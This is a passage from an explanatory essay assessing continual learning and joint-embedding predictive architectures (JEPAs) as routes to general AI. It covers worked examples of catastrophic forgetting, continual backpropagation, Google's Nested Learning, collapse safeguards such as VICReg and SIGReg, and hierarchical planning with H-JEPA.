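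Supporters reply that engineers need not start evolution from scratch. Clune worked with Sakana AI on the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code and keeps an archive of past versions. Its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. This answers the objection about computation well, but it undermines much of the claim that general AI needs a different foundation, since the language model supplies most of the ability.

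Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies "may be a necessary ingredient for superintelligence" because these methods can learn from final results without human guidance on each step. Reinforcement learning can do that too, as GRPO did in their experiments.

Evolving weights has reached stage 2, where it has been used to fine-tune language models of up to 14 billion parameters. Networks whose wiring is evolved, as in NEAT, remain small. Evolutionary search has also reached stage 3 in absorbed form, through model merging and systems like AlphaEvolve. No company behind a leading language model has said that it trains the model's weights by evolution.

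## Continual learning

In continual learning, a single network gains knowledge and skills from new data during its lifetime without losing old ones, whereas neuroevolution changes networks from one generation to the next. Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because people and animals always learn this way. LLMs, by contrast, stop learning when their developers release them.

Continual learning is more of an unsolved problem than an invention, and researchers have proposed many solutions since the 1980s. Ordinary training fails at it in two ways. A network can lose what it has already learned (catastrophic forgetting), or it can lose the ability to learn anything new (loss of plasticity).

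### How one task erases another

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the sums that involve 1, such as 7 + 1. Once it had learned them, they trained it on the sums that involve 2. After a few passes through the new sums, it got most of the old ones wrong, and soon it got almost none right. People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but more gradually.

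A network with two weights and no hidden neurons can show why forgetting happens. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and each task has one example. In task A, the input (1, 0) should give 1. In task B, the input (2, 1) should give −1. Training on A from zero gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. With these weights, the output for B is 2, which is 3 too high, so gradient descent lowers both weights, and w₁ falls twice as fast because its input is twice as large. Training ends at w₁ = −0.2 and w₂ = −0.6. The output for B is now correct, but the output for A has fallen from 1 to −0.2.

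The network had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −3 solve them. Gradient descent did not find these weights because B's loss contains no information about A.

### Remedies for forgetting

*Replay* mixes old examples with new ones. If the small network trains on both examples at once, it settles at (1, −3). AI companies already use replay when they update their models, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. But replay requires keeping the old data and paying to train on it again.

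*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, keeps no old examples. It adds a penalty to the loss for task B:

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how strongly the weights are protected. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the network's answers on task A are to weight i. In the example, the answer on task A depends entirely on w₁ and not at all on w₂, so F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0. The penalty holds w₁ near 1 and leaves w₂ free, and training again ends at (1, −3). In a real network, most weights matter a little to many tasks. After enough tasks, the penalties either hold nearly all the weights in place, which blocks new learning, or are too weak to protect what the network learned before.

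*Separate parameters* give each task its own weights, so later training cannot overwrite task A, but the system grows with every task and has to know which task it faces. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common related method, trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. *Transformer* compares it to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but could not turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. In February 2026 Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces the extra weights without the usual training run.

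Sutton favours another remedy, a separate step size for every weight. The last row of the table shows its effect when the step size for w₁ is 100 times smaller than that for w₂.

| Method | Weights after task B | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (−0.2, −0.6) | −0.2 | −1 |
| Replay | (1, −3) | 1 | −1 |
| EWC | (1, −3) | 1 | −1 |
| Separate parameters | (1, 0) for A, (−0.4, −0.2) for B | 1 | −1 |
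| Separate step sizes | (0.94, −2.88) | 0.94 | −1 |

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also fail to learn new tasks, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Ordinary neurons can die, much as capsules do. If a neuron's weights drift until it outputs zero for every input, backpropagation stops changing them, and a network with many dead neurons has fewer left to learn with.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) showed how serious this problem can be. The experiment used a long series of equally difficult tasks, each of which was to distinguish two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as cats from houses or stop signs from school buses. For each task, a small convolutional network trained on 1,200 pictures, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and was tested on 200 others.

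On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, it performed about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The decline occurred at every step size reported, and varying a wide range of other settings only changed when it began.

They found the same pattern in two other settings:

- *Growing CIFAR-100.* An 18-layer ResNet learned five classes, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting could not explain a decline. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.
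- *A walking robot.* A simulated ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning with PPO. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, it adapted worse each time. With constant friction it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt.

The robot result is more worrying for a system meant to learn throughout its life, because the ant's environment had not changed. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues had already found in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that agents cycling through Atari games lose the ability to learn them.

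### Reinitialising a few neurons

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation. It trains the network as usual and, from time to time, replaces the least useful hidden neuron in a layer with a new one:

1. *Measure.* The usefulness of a neuron is the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, as a running average. A neuron with output 0.5 and outgoing weights 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. One with output 2 and outgoing weights 0.01 and 0.02 scores only 0.06, although it is more active.
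2. *Replace.* The neuron with the lowest score gets new random incoming weights. Its outgoing weights become zero, so the change does not disturb what the network already computes.
3. *Protect.* The new neuron is safe from replacement for a set number of updates, because its score also starts at zero.

Continual backpropagation rarely replaces neurons. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it replaced about one of the last layer's 512 neurons every 200 updates, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. On the ImageNet tasks, it was the best method tested and kept its accuracy for 5,000 tasks. The ant kept improving throughout 50 million steps, but only when continual backpropagation was combined with a little L2 regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small.

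L2 regularisation alone also preserved plasticity on the ImageNet tasks, and developers use a close relative of it when they train LLMs. But L2 regularisation is not a complete answer, because the ResNet that fell behind on CIFAR-100 already had it. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trace the failure to the loss becoming nearly flat in most directions when a new task begins, which leaves gradient descent little slope to follow.

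Nobody knows how much plasticity a large language model would lose in continual learning. Dohare and colleagues said that a systematic study would cost too much because a single training run costs millions of dollars. In a related test on scrambled MNIST digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones.

### The case that this is the missing piece

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, made the best-known version of the case in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building LLM tools for his show, and he rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts. His main complaint was that they did not improve, whereas his human editors had improved by noticing many small things for themselves.

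Patel asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After a mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next. No instructions, however good, would let a beginner play Charlie Parker. He thinks people currently have to teach LLMs this way. A model picks up his preferences within a session but loses them when the session ends, and summaries carry over only part of what it learned. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would undo an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason.

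*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* notes that companies were paying for special training environments to teach models individual skills such as using Excel. It argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes that training pointless, or they will not, and AGI is not imminent. I think this leaves out a third possibility, that companies teach enough skills in advance to cover most office work. Such a system would be less flexible than a person, but it could still change the economy a great deal.

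Sutton and Javed start from a more general principle, which they call the *big world hypothesis* and have built their company, Oak Lab, around. It says that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. The world contains other agents, and no mind can fully model another as complex as itself. Every agent therefore relies on rough approximations and has to keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. They told Sequoia Capital that simulations and synthetic data cannot remove this need, because people have to build them and they are always smaller than the real world. To illustrate the brain's ability to adapt, Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to do it again by watching their feet.

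The hypothesis is a good reason to expect that any system will meet things its training did not cover. It does not settle whether the system must store what it learns in its weights, and a large enough written record might work for many jobs.

Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His proposed cure combines a learned step size for each weight with continual backpropagation. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would change only the weights that need to change. This works in the two-weight network because w₂ is irrelevant to task A. In a large network, it is hard to work out which weights to protect before the later tasks are known. Javed said that nobody could add the method to an existing LLM, because the network has to learn how to learn from the start of training. He also expects the first results to be worse than those of current methods.

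Neither Sutton and Javed nor Dohare and colleagues, in their 2024 experiments, have shown that the combination works. Dohare and colleagues tested each ImageNet network only on its current task and let the CIFAR-100 network keep practising the old classes, so they did not test whether a network remembers what it has stopped practising. Their results support a cure for loss of plasticity in small networks, but it is so far only a prediction that forgetting can be cured too.

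Steven Byrnes argues that LLMs cannot acquire this ability by imitating people who have it. Suppose a transformer is trained to imitate a deep Q network, a program that learns Atari games from the score, as it improves at Breakout over a million steps. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it has to continue improving as the deep Q network would. The deep Q network improved by repeatedly changing its own weights, but the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its temporary activity. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can mimic a few steps of learning this way, but argues that it cannot mimic millions. Similarly, he thinks an LLM can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying mathematics, but not the process by which they would spend years building a new field.

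Byrnes does not conclude that LLMs are a dead end. The argument applies only to a frozen model that learned by imitation. It does not rule out a program that repeatedly gathers new data and retrains the model, because the learning would then come from the retraining.

### Notes, long contexts and the next model

The main reply is that machines may not need to learn the way humans do. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, describes a system made entirely of existing parts. While a model works on a task, everything it has found stays in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. When it finishes, it writes a few short notes that it will always see, such as a company's preferred language, and longer documentation that it can look up.

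The essay illustrates the capacity with invented numbers. Half of a window of 1 million tokens is reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then a new version of the model may be out, which can compress the old notes and starts with more knowledge. The essay attributes the poor results so far to models being bad at writing and using notes, and proposes training them by rewarding notes that help a later copy of the model do its work. It includes no test of this proposal.

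People have to store knowledge in long-term memory because they can hold only a few things in mind at a time. A machine that can keep several books in its context has less need to. I find this convincing for knowledge that someone could write down, which covers most of what a new employee learns about a company's customers, files and habits. Written notes are not enough for Patel's saxophone student or for a scientist in a new field. Byrnes doubts that a frozen model could read the textbook of a science wholly unlike its training data and then criticise and extend it. The essay concedes that real gains in intelligence would come only with the next model.

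That concession matters for the argument about a missing ingredient, because developers already update their models' weights with newer data between versions. The industry as a whole therefore does learn continually, though slowly and at great expense, and no single user can direct the process.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has shortened the cycle by regularly updating the weights of Tab, its autocomplete model, and apparently those of Composer, its coding model, using data from many users. Javed accepts both as examples of continual learning but calls the method very inefficient. As he understands it, the company collects a large batch of data for each update because training on a single example would damage what the model already knows. This requires thousands of users who do similar things. It also gives them all the same model, so one programmer cannot teach a personal copy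 something that the others do not want.

Some people at Anthropic expected faster progress. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Patel was more cautious. In December he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that he expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

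Douglas's prediction has not come true in a sense Patel or Sutton would accept. The leading models of 2026 still have fixed weights after release, as far as their developers have said. Amodei's statement is harder to judge, because he has also suggested that longer contexts could provide much of what continual learning would. If he is right, continual learning may become less important even if no one solves it.

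### Nested Learning

The most discussed attempt to build continual learning into a language model is Google's *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025). It points out that a transformer's parts change at two extreme speeds. Attention responds to every token, while the weights that store long-term knowledge never change after training. The paper's model, Hope, adds speeds in between by replacing a single block of ordinary layers with a chain of blocks. Each block adds up its weight changes and applies them at its own interval.

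Suppose three blocks update every 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens respectively. Over 8,192 tokens, the fast block changes 16 times, the middle one four times and the slow one once. If new text overwrites something in the fast block, the slower blocks may still hold it and can help restore it. Hope also replaces attention with a memory that learns how to update itself as the model reads. A variant called Hope-Attention keeps ordinary attention and adds only the chain of blocks.

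The table compares Hope with a transformer that Behrouz and colleagues trained from scratch in the same way. The language models had 1.3 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion tokens. In the retrieval tests, a model had to find items hidden in 16,000 tokens of text.

| Test | Hope | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text (perplexity, lower is better) | 14.4 | 17.9 |
| Average of eight language and common-sense tests (%) | 58.0 | 53.4 |
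| Finding a pass-key (%) | 100 | 79.8 |
| Finding a number (%) | 78.2 | 94.2 |
| Finding a long random identifier (%) | 24.8 | 40.8 |
| Finding the right line among many similar ones (%) | 14.8 | 61.4 |

Hope predicts text better at this size but is much worse at retrieving exact details, which is a large part of what people want from a memory. Hope-Attention scored about the same as the transformer on the last three tests.

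For continual learning, the researchers started from Meta's open Llama 3 models, with up to 8 billion parameters. They set the existing blocks to update at different speeds and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. On three tests that kept adding new categories of text, with 70 to 150 in all, the adapted models were more accurate than EWC, ordinary learning from context, and a method with a separate external learner.

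In another test, models had to learn to translate from two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The ordinary model lost most of what it had picked up from the text. The version with three extra memory levels did almost as well as a model that had learned each language separately. This is the best evidence for the design, because the ordinary model failed in the way the extra levels are supposed to prevent.

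The tests are still far from the task of learning a job. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication *Transformer* that the idea was not new and that the models were probably only forgetting a little less. When an investor asked Behrouz whether his results were enough to reach continual learning, he said he doubted it. *VisionHOPE* (2026) has since applied the design to image models, adding a control on step sizes that keeps the self-modifying updates stable.

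### What would count as a solution

Patel's test is practical. After six months, an AI video editor should understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. Liu asks for a system that gathers its own training data from new experiences, works out what problem it faces, and absorbs the result without overwriting older knowledge. A convincing demonstration would have to meet four conditions:

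- The system learns from the experience of one deployment, without engineers preparing the data.
- It keeps its old skills without constant practice.
- It learns as quickly after years of use as it did at the start.
- It does better than a frozen copy of itself that can keep notes and search them.

Continual backpropagation meets the learning-speed condition in small networks over thousands of tasks. Hope makes some progress on keeping old skills. I know of no large system that has met the last condition over months of real work, and that condition is the one that would settle the disagreement between Patel and his critics.

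Continual learning would also create a new safety problem. Developers test a model before they release it, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that those tests may no longer be valid if the model keeps changing.

Continual learning has reached stage 2 with Nested Learning, which has been applied to models of up to 8 billion parameters. Continual backpropagation remains at stage 1. A limited form of continual learning has reached stage 3 with Cursor's updates, through which the model learns from its users in batches and on the company's schedule.

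## Joint-embedding predictive architectures

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a neural network that learns by predicting an internal representation of one piece of data from that of another. For example, it can turn two successive video frames into lists of numbers, called embeddings or latent representations, and learn to predict the second list from the first. An ordinary video generator instead predicts every pixel of the next frame. Yann LeCun proposed the design in 2022, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, as the core of a system that could plan its actions.

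According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun considers LLMs a dead end. In *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University, he advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs. He rejects the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised, but he has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people.

### Siamese networks and world models

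Joint embedding and prediction are both older than the name JEPA. In 1993 Jane Bromley, LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs introduced the Siamese network to verify signatures. Two copies of a network with identical weights each turned a signature into a vector, and the system accepted the pair if the vectors were close. A JEPA keeps the paired encoders and usually adds a network that predicts one vector from the other.

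The other half is the world model, a learned model that predicts the effects of an action. LeCun traces the idea to optimal control in the early 1960s, when engineers planned by adjusting the controls in a mathematical model. Many current efforts go back to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, according to Fortune (2026). Their agent compressed each frame of a game into a short vector, learned to predict the next vector, and trained its controller inside that learned model. DreamerV3, one of AXIOM's opponents in the Gameworld tests, descends from their work. Both systems trained their encoders by reconstructing the frame, which a JEPA does not do.

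### The case against predicting pixels

LeCun accepts that predicting the next token works very well for text, where the number of possible tokens is limited. Video is different because countless different frames could come next.

Suppose a ball starts at position 1. In half of the training clips it stays there, and in the other half it rolls to position 3. If a model is trained to minimize squared error and must give a single answer, its best prediction is 2, where the ball never ends up. In real video, the same averaging produces a blur. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field of grass, where the path of a moving object is predictable but the exact position of every blade is not. A model that predicts pixels has to try to predict both.

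Modern video generators avoid the blur by sampling one possible future. LeCun still objects that they have to model every detail, including details that don't matter for planning.

LeCun also compares an LLM's training data with what a child sees. An LLM typically trains on about 30 trillion tokens of text at 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Reading that text would take a person 400,000 years at nine hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If two million optic nerve fibres each carry about one byte a second, the child's eyes have delivered 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. He concludes that a four-year-old has taken in more data than an LLM is trained on, and that human-level AI needs data from the real world.

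The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What the eye sees now is almost the same as what it saw a moment ago, while people write text to tell one another things they don't already know. LeCun's own design depends on this, since a JEPA is supposed to discard most of what a camera records. Children born blind receive almost none of those bytes and still learn to talk and reason. They do learn from touch and movement, so a weaker claim is still plausible, that acting in the world teaches things that text leaves out. Even if that claim is true, it is no reason to prefer a JEPA, because a video generator can learn from the same footage.

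### Collapse

A JEPA has an encoder f, which turns an observation x into an embedding, and a predictor g. The predictor receives the embedding of one observation, sometimes with an action a, and tries to match the embedding of the next observation x′. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, write the loss in this general form:

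L = ‖g(f(x), a) − f(x′)‖² + λR

The first term is the prediction error, and R is a safeguard with weight λ. Without some safeguard, the network learns nothing useful, because a JEPA produces its own target and can reduce the error by making that target easier to predict. A pixel predictor can't do this because its target is fixed.

In the ball example, the encoder multiplies the ball's position by a weight w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. Averaged over the two kinds of clip, the prediction error is w² × ((p − 2)² + 1). The best predictor has p = 2, but with w = 1 the error is still 1 because the ball's path is unpredictable. Shrinking w to 0.1 cuts the error to 0.01, and w = 0 cuts it to zero. The encoder then outputs 0 for every frame, the predictor correctly predicts 0, and the embeddings no longer distinguish one position from another. Researchers call this collapse. In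 a milder form, dimensional collapse, the embeddings still vary but use only a few of their dimensions.

There are several remedies:

- *Contrastive pairs.* The loss also includes mismatched pairs, such as the start of one video and the end of another, and rewards the network for keeping their embeddings apart. A constant encoder fails, because it puts every pair at distance zero. LeCun wants the field to abandon this method. One common criticism is that it needs many mismatched pairs to cover all the ways in which two things can differ.
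- *A slowly updated target encoder.* A second copy of the encoder produces the target. Backpropagation does not touch this copy, whose weights drift slowly towards those of the first. In the ball example, if the copy's weight stays at 1, the error becomes (pw − 2)² + 1. Shrinking w to 0.1 now raises the error from 1 to 4.24. But if both encoders ever reached zero, the error would be zero again, so the trick steers training away from collapse without ruling it out.
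- *VICReg.* This safeguard has two parts. The variance part penalises any number in the embedding whose standard deviation across a batch of examples falls below a target, usually 1. The covariance part penalises numbers that rise and fall together. If four frames have the embeddings (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each number varies enough, but the second only repeats the first, so the covariance part objects.
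- *SIGReg.* This newer safeguard pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian cloud, a bell curve of equal width in every direction. It projects them onto many random lines and tests whether the points on each line form a bell curve. A constant encoder produces a single spike on every line and fails at once.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), which introduced SIGReg, compares the earlier search for safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole. It also proves that embeddings are best for later tasks when they are spread evenly in all directions. If they are stretched in one direction, a simple classifier trained on them depends more on which examples it happened to see.

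Terver and colleagues tested the two regularisers on CIFAR-10 by training a network without labels and then fitting a simple classifier to its embeddings. The regularisers' best scores were close: 91.0% for SIGReg and 90.1% for VICReg. Averaged over the settings tried, SIGReg scored 89.2% and VICReg 84.9%. A bad choice of weights could still make either fail, and the worst VICReg run scored 10%, the same as guessing.

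A JEPA is supposed to learn the predictable features of its input. The safeguard against collapse forces the encoder to put some information into its embedding, and the prediction error favours information that the model can predict.

### Planning in the embedding space

LeCun contrasts two kinds of agent. LLM-based agents map a situation directly to an action. His alternative searches for actions that a world model predicts will succeed. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a typical procedure:

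1. Encode the current camera image and an image of the goal.
2. Draw many random sequences of actions.
3. Use the predictor to work out the embedding that each sequence would lead to.
4. Keep the sequences that end closest to the goal's embedding, draw new ones that resemble them, and repeat.
5. Carry out the first few actions, take a new picture and start again.

If a gripper's embedding is 0 and the goal's is 3, a plan that moves the gripper's embedding by 1 and then 1 ends at 2 and has a cost of 1, while a plan that moves it by 2 and then 1 reaches 3 and has a cost of 0. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so small errors build up by the last step.

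The network needs no reward or task-specific training, because a new goal can be set by giving it a new image. The method does require that a state whose embedding is close to the goal's is also only a few actions from the goal.

### From photographs to a robot arm

The first JEPA for images, I-JEPA (2023), hid blocks of a photograph and predicted their embeddings from the visible part. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it needed much less computation than methods that rebuild the missing pixels or use contrastive pairs. V-JEPA applied the same approach to video.

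V-JEPA 2 (2025) is the largest test so far. Assran and colleagues at Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and a million images, using a slowly updated target encoder. The model has 1.2 billion parameters, according to TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). A small classifier on top of the finished encoder recognised 77.3% of the actions in a test that depends on motion. The model also beat earlier systems at predicting a person's next action in a kitchen.

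Scaling improved accuracy slowly. Increasing the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million added 1.0 percentage point to average accuracy on six recognition tests, and enlarging the encoder from 300 million to over a billion parameters added 1.5. With longer training and higher-resolution video as well, the total gain was 4.0 points, to 88.2%.

To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of 300 million parameters on 62 hours of robot recordings that included the arm's movements. They then tested the system on robot arms under controlled conditions in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings. According to TuttoTech, the system completed 65% to 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects. For the longer tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of intermediate goals.

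This is good evidence that watching video can replace much of the robot's own practice. It also poses a problem for LeCun's data comparison. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and it still failed at a fifth to a third of simple pick-and-place tasks. Defenders can reply that internet video is passive and that a child learns by choosing what to touch, but that would mean the number of bytes is not what matters.

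LeJEPA (November 2025) simplified training by using only the prediction error and SIGReg, with no slowly updated copy of the network. Balestriero and LeCun report stable training for a network of 1.8 billion parameters. A smaller version, trained on ImageNet without labels, reached 79% accuracy with a simple classifier on top. LeJEPA also beat much larger general-purpose image models on galaxy photographs when trained directly on such images.

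LeWorldModel (March 2026) applies the recipe to actions. It has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics chip, using recordings of pixels and actions. It was tested only on simulated tasks. On Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, its success rate was 18% higher than that of its closest predecessor, which needed a loss with seven terms. It also planned up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large pretrained image encoder.

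### H-JEPA and long plans

In his lecture, LeCun uses a trip from New York to Paris to explain why planning needs several levels. The traveler decides to go to the airport at the top level, to take a taxi at the next, and how to handle the stairs at a lower one. Nobody plans the whole journey as a sequence of muscle movements.

In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) built a version of this. Each level has its own embeddings and predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below. The top level plans towards the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the next level down, until the lowest level outputs actual movements. They tested it on Visual AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, using LeWorldModel as the single-level version.

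| Levels | Success on Visual AntMaze (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 (LeWorldModel) | 18.0 |
| 2 | 39.3 |
| 3 | 73.3 |
| 4 | 63.3 |

The higher levels kept the robot's position and lost the pose of its legs, which changes too quickly to predict far ahead. This made distances more useful. At the lowest level, almost every place far from the goal looked equally far away, so distance couldn't guide the planner, while at higher levels it fell smoothly along the corridors. Using a higher level only to measure distance, with no subgoals, raised success to at most 31%. A model with the same levels in time but one shared embedding space did about half as well as three-level H-JEPA. The result therefore depended on both the subgoals and the separate embedding spaces.

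On Push-T, two levels did at least as well as one, but adding a third made the planner much worse. Zhang and colleagues think the three-level model had too little training data. Push-T recordings are short, and a three-level model needs longer clips, so it could use only 58% as many training examples as the single-level model. If they are right, the problem is fixable, but deeper hierarchies need long recordings, which are scarce for real robots.

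They also trained H-JEPA on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, but scored its plans only by how closely the planned arm path followed a human operator's. They have not yet tried it on a physical robot.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-JEPA*, examined 30 H-JEPA models from outside the original group. On long tasks, searching for actions took about 97% of the running time, and an average episode could take 92.5 seconds on a fast chip. Plans with a lower predicted cost did not always work better. On Push-T, the original search found plans with a predicted cost of 16.9 and succeeded 42% of the time, while a learned planner's plans had a predicted cost of 73.7 and succeeded 48% of the time. This is probably because a thorough search finds the places where the world model is wrong.

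Their remedy was to train small networks that propose promising actions straight away, and to use the world model only to choose among them. This was roughly 10 to 19 times faster on long tasks and raised success by up to 33 points. It also brings back some of the direct mapping from situation to action that LeCun criticises in LLM agents.

### What the encoder throws away

The main risk in the design is that the encoder may keep what is predictable and discard what is important. Discarding the robot's legs helped in the maze. On the DROID recordings, however, the encoder kept the room, which was easiest to predict because it stays the same throughout a clip, and discarded the robot arm, so planning failed completely. Zhang and colleagues fixed this with an extra term that makes the network infer the action taken between two consecutive embeddings. In a simple two-room navigation task, Terver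 and colleagues found that success was 97% with this term and 1% without it.

*Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), from a different group, identifies another omission. LeWorldModel's target is the embedding of one still frame, which does not show velocity. A photograph of a ball in mid-air looks the same whether the ball is rising or falling. No encoder, however large, can recover the difference from that frame, and the best possible prediction from it averages the two futures.

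In the released LeWorldModel networks for four tasks, a simple readout of the embeddings recovered positions almost perfectly, but its velocity estimates were no better than chance. In a second test, the Push-T simulation ran twice from the same picture with opposite velocities, without the friction that normally stops the block. The true paths ended more than 230 pixels apart, but the model predicted the direction correctly only 47.5% of the time.

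The standard tasks had hidden the problem because they barely require velocity. A predictor that sees several past frames can also partly make up for it. But a goal picture still does not specify that the planner should stop at the goal instead of passing through it at speed. The proposed fix, TI-JEPA, splits the embedding into a part for position and a part computed from the change between frames. On two classic control tasks, it finished 55% and 64% closer to the goal than a version without the second part. The argument does not apply to V-JEPA 2's video training, since its encoder reads patches of video that each span two frames.

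JEPAs are also far from handling language and reasoning. V-JEPA 2 can answer questions about a video only after researchers attach its encoder to an LLM, which supplies the words and much of the reasoning. H-JEPA takes its goals as pictures, and its designers list goals in words as future work. The leading models of 2026 prove theorems and write software, and no JEPA competes on tests of those skills. LeCun would reply that these are the wrong tests. He said of language systems, according to Fortune, that "they are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". V-JEPA 2's results show that a JEPA can do somewhat better there, in a narrow set of tasks.

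### Generative world models

Most world models generate images. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sorted 163 systems published since 2018 and found 100 that generate video step by step or by diffusion, the method behind most image generators. Only five were JEPAs. The count understates interest in JEPAs because it excludes research on learning representations without actions, but generative models are still more common.

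Generative models have more public demonstrations. The company General Intuition and the laboratory Kyutai trained one called MIRA on 10,000 hours of the video game Rocket League. According to ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*, it simulates a four-player match in real time at 20 frames a second and responds to the players' key presses. This counts against LeCun's strongest claim, that generative models built on tokens "simply do not work" for noisy, continuous data such as video. His weaker claim, that they waste effort, is still open.

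Wang and colleagues report that in the generators' output, objects appear and vanish, the geometry of a scene drifts, collisions look wrong, and the same action can have different effects at different moments. They attribute these faults to the generators learning how videos usually look instead of the laws behind them. A JEPA learns from the same kind of data and has no special access to those laws either, but its mistakes are harder to see because its prediction is a list of numbers. A person can inspect that prediction only by training a separate network to draw a picture from it.

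The best evidence for JEPAs is faster planning. TuttoTech reports that the robot version of V-JEPA 2 was up to 30 times faster than Cosmos, Nvidia's generative world model. Generative models have the advantage of being less prone to collapse during training, because an embedding used to reconstruct an image must contain information about it.

Some systems combine the two. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released one of them, PAN 2, in November 2026. It predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the video so that people can check the prediction against what happened, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). Even if general intelligence requires a world model, it may not require a JEPA, because researchers have at least two other ways to build a world model, and LLM companies could adopt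 whichever works.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. The company was less than three months old when it announced its first funding round on 10 March 2026. It raised $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors include Nvidia, Samsung, Temasek and Jeff Bezos's investment office. In *Official launch* (2026), AMI says it aims to build AI that understands how the world works, has lasting memory, plans before it acts, and is safe and controllable.

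In his lecture, LeCun is more specific about customers. A modern jet engine has more than 1,000 sensors, and an Airbus A380 has 25,000, measured thousands of times a second. Nobody can write down equations for everything in such a machine, but he hopes a hierarchy of JEPAs could learn to predict its behaviour from the sensor readings. Such machines are a more plausible first market than household robots, because the data already exist and language is of little use. In the long run, he wants AMI to become the main provider of intelligent systems.

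The company has published research but has not announced a product. H-JEPA, co-written by LeCun and other AMI researchers, is its clearest result so far, and it runs small models in simulation. That is reasonable output for a company less than a year old. Despite a billion dollars in funding, though, the company has not yet tested LeCun's main claim. A test would require a JEPA that learns new physical tasks about as quickly as a person does.

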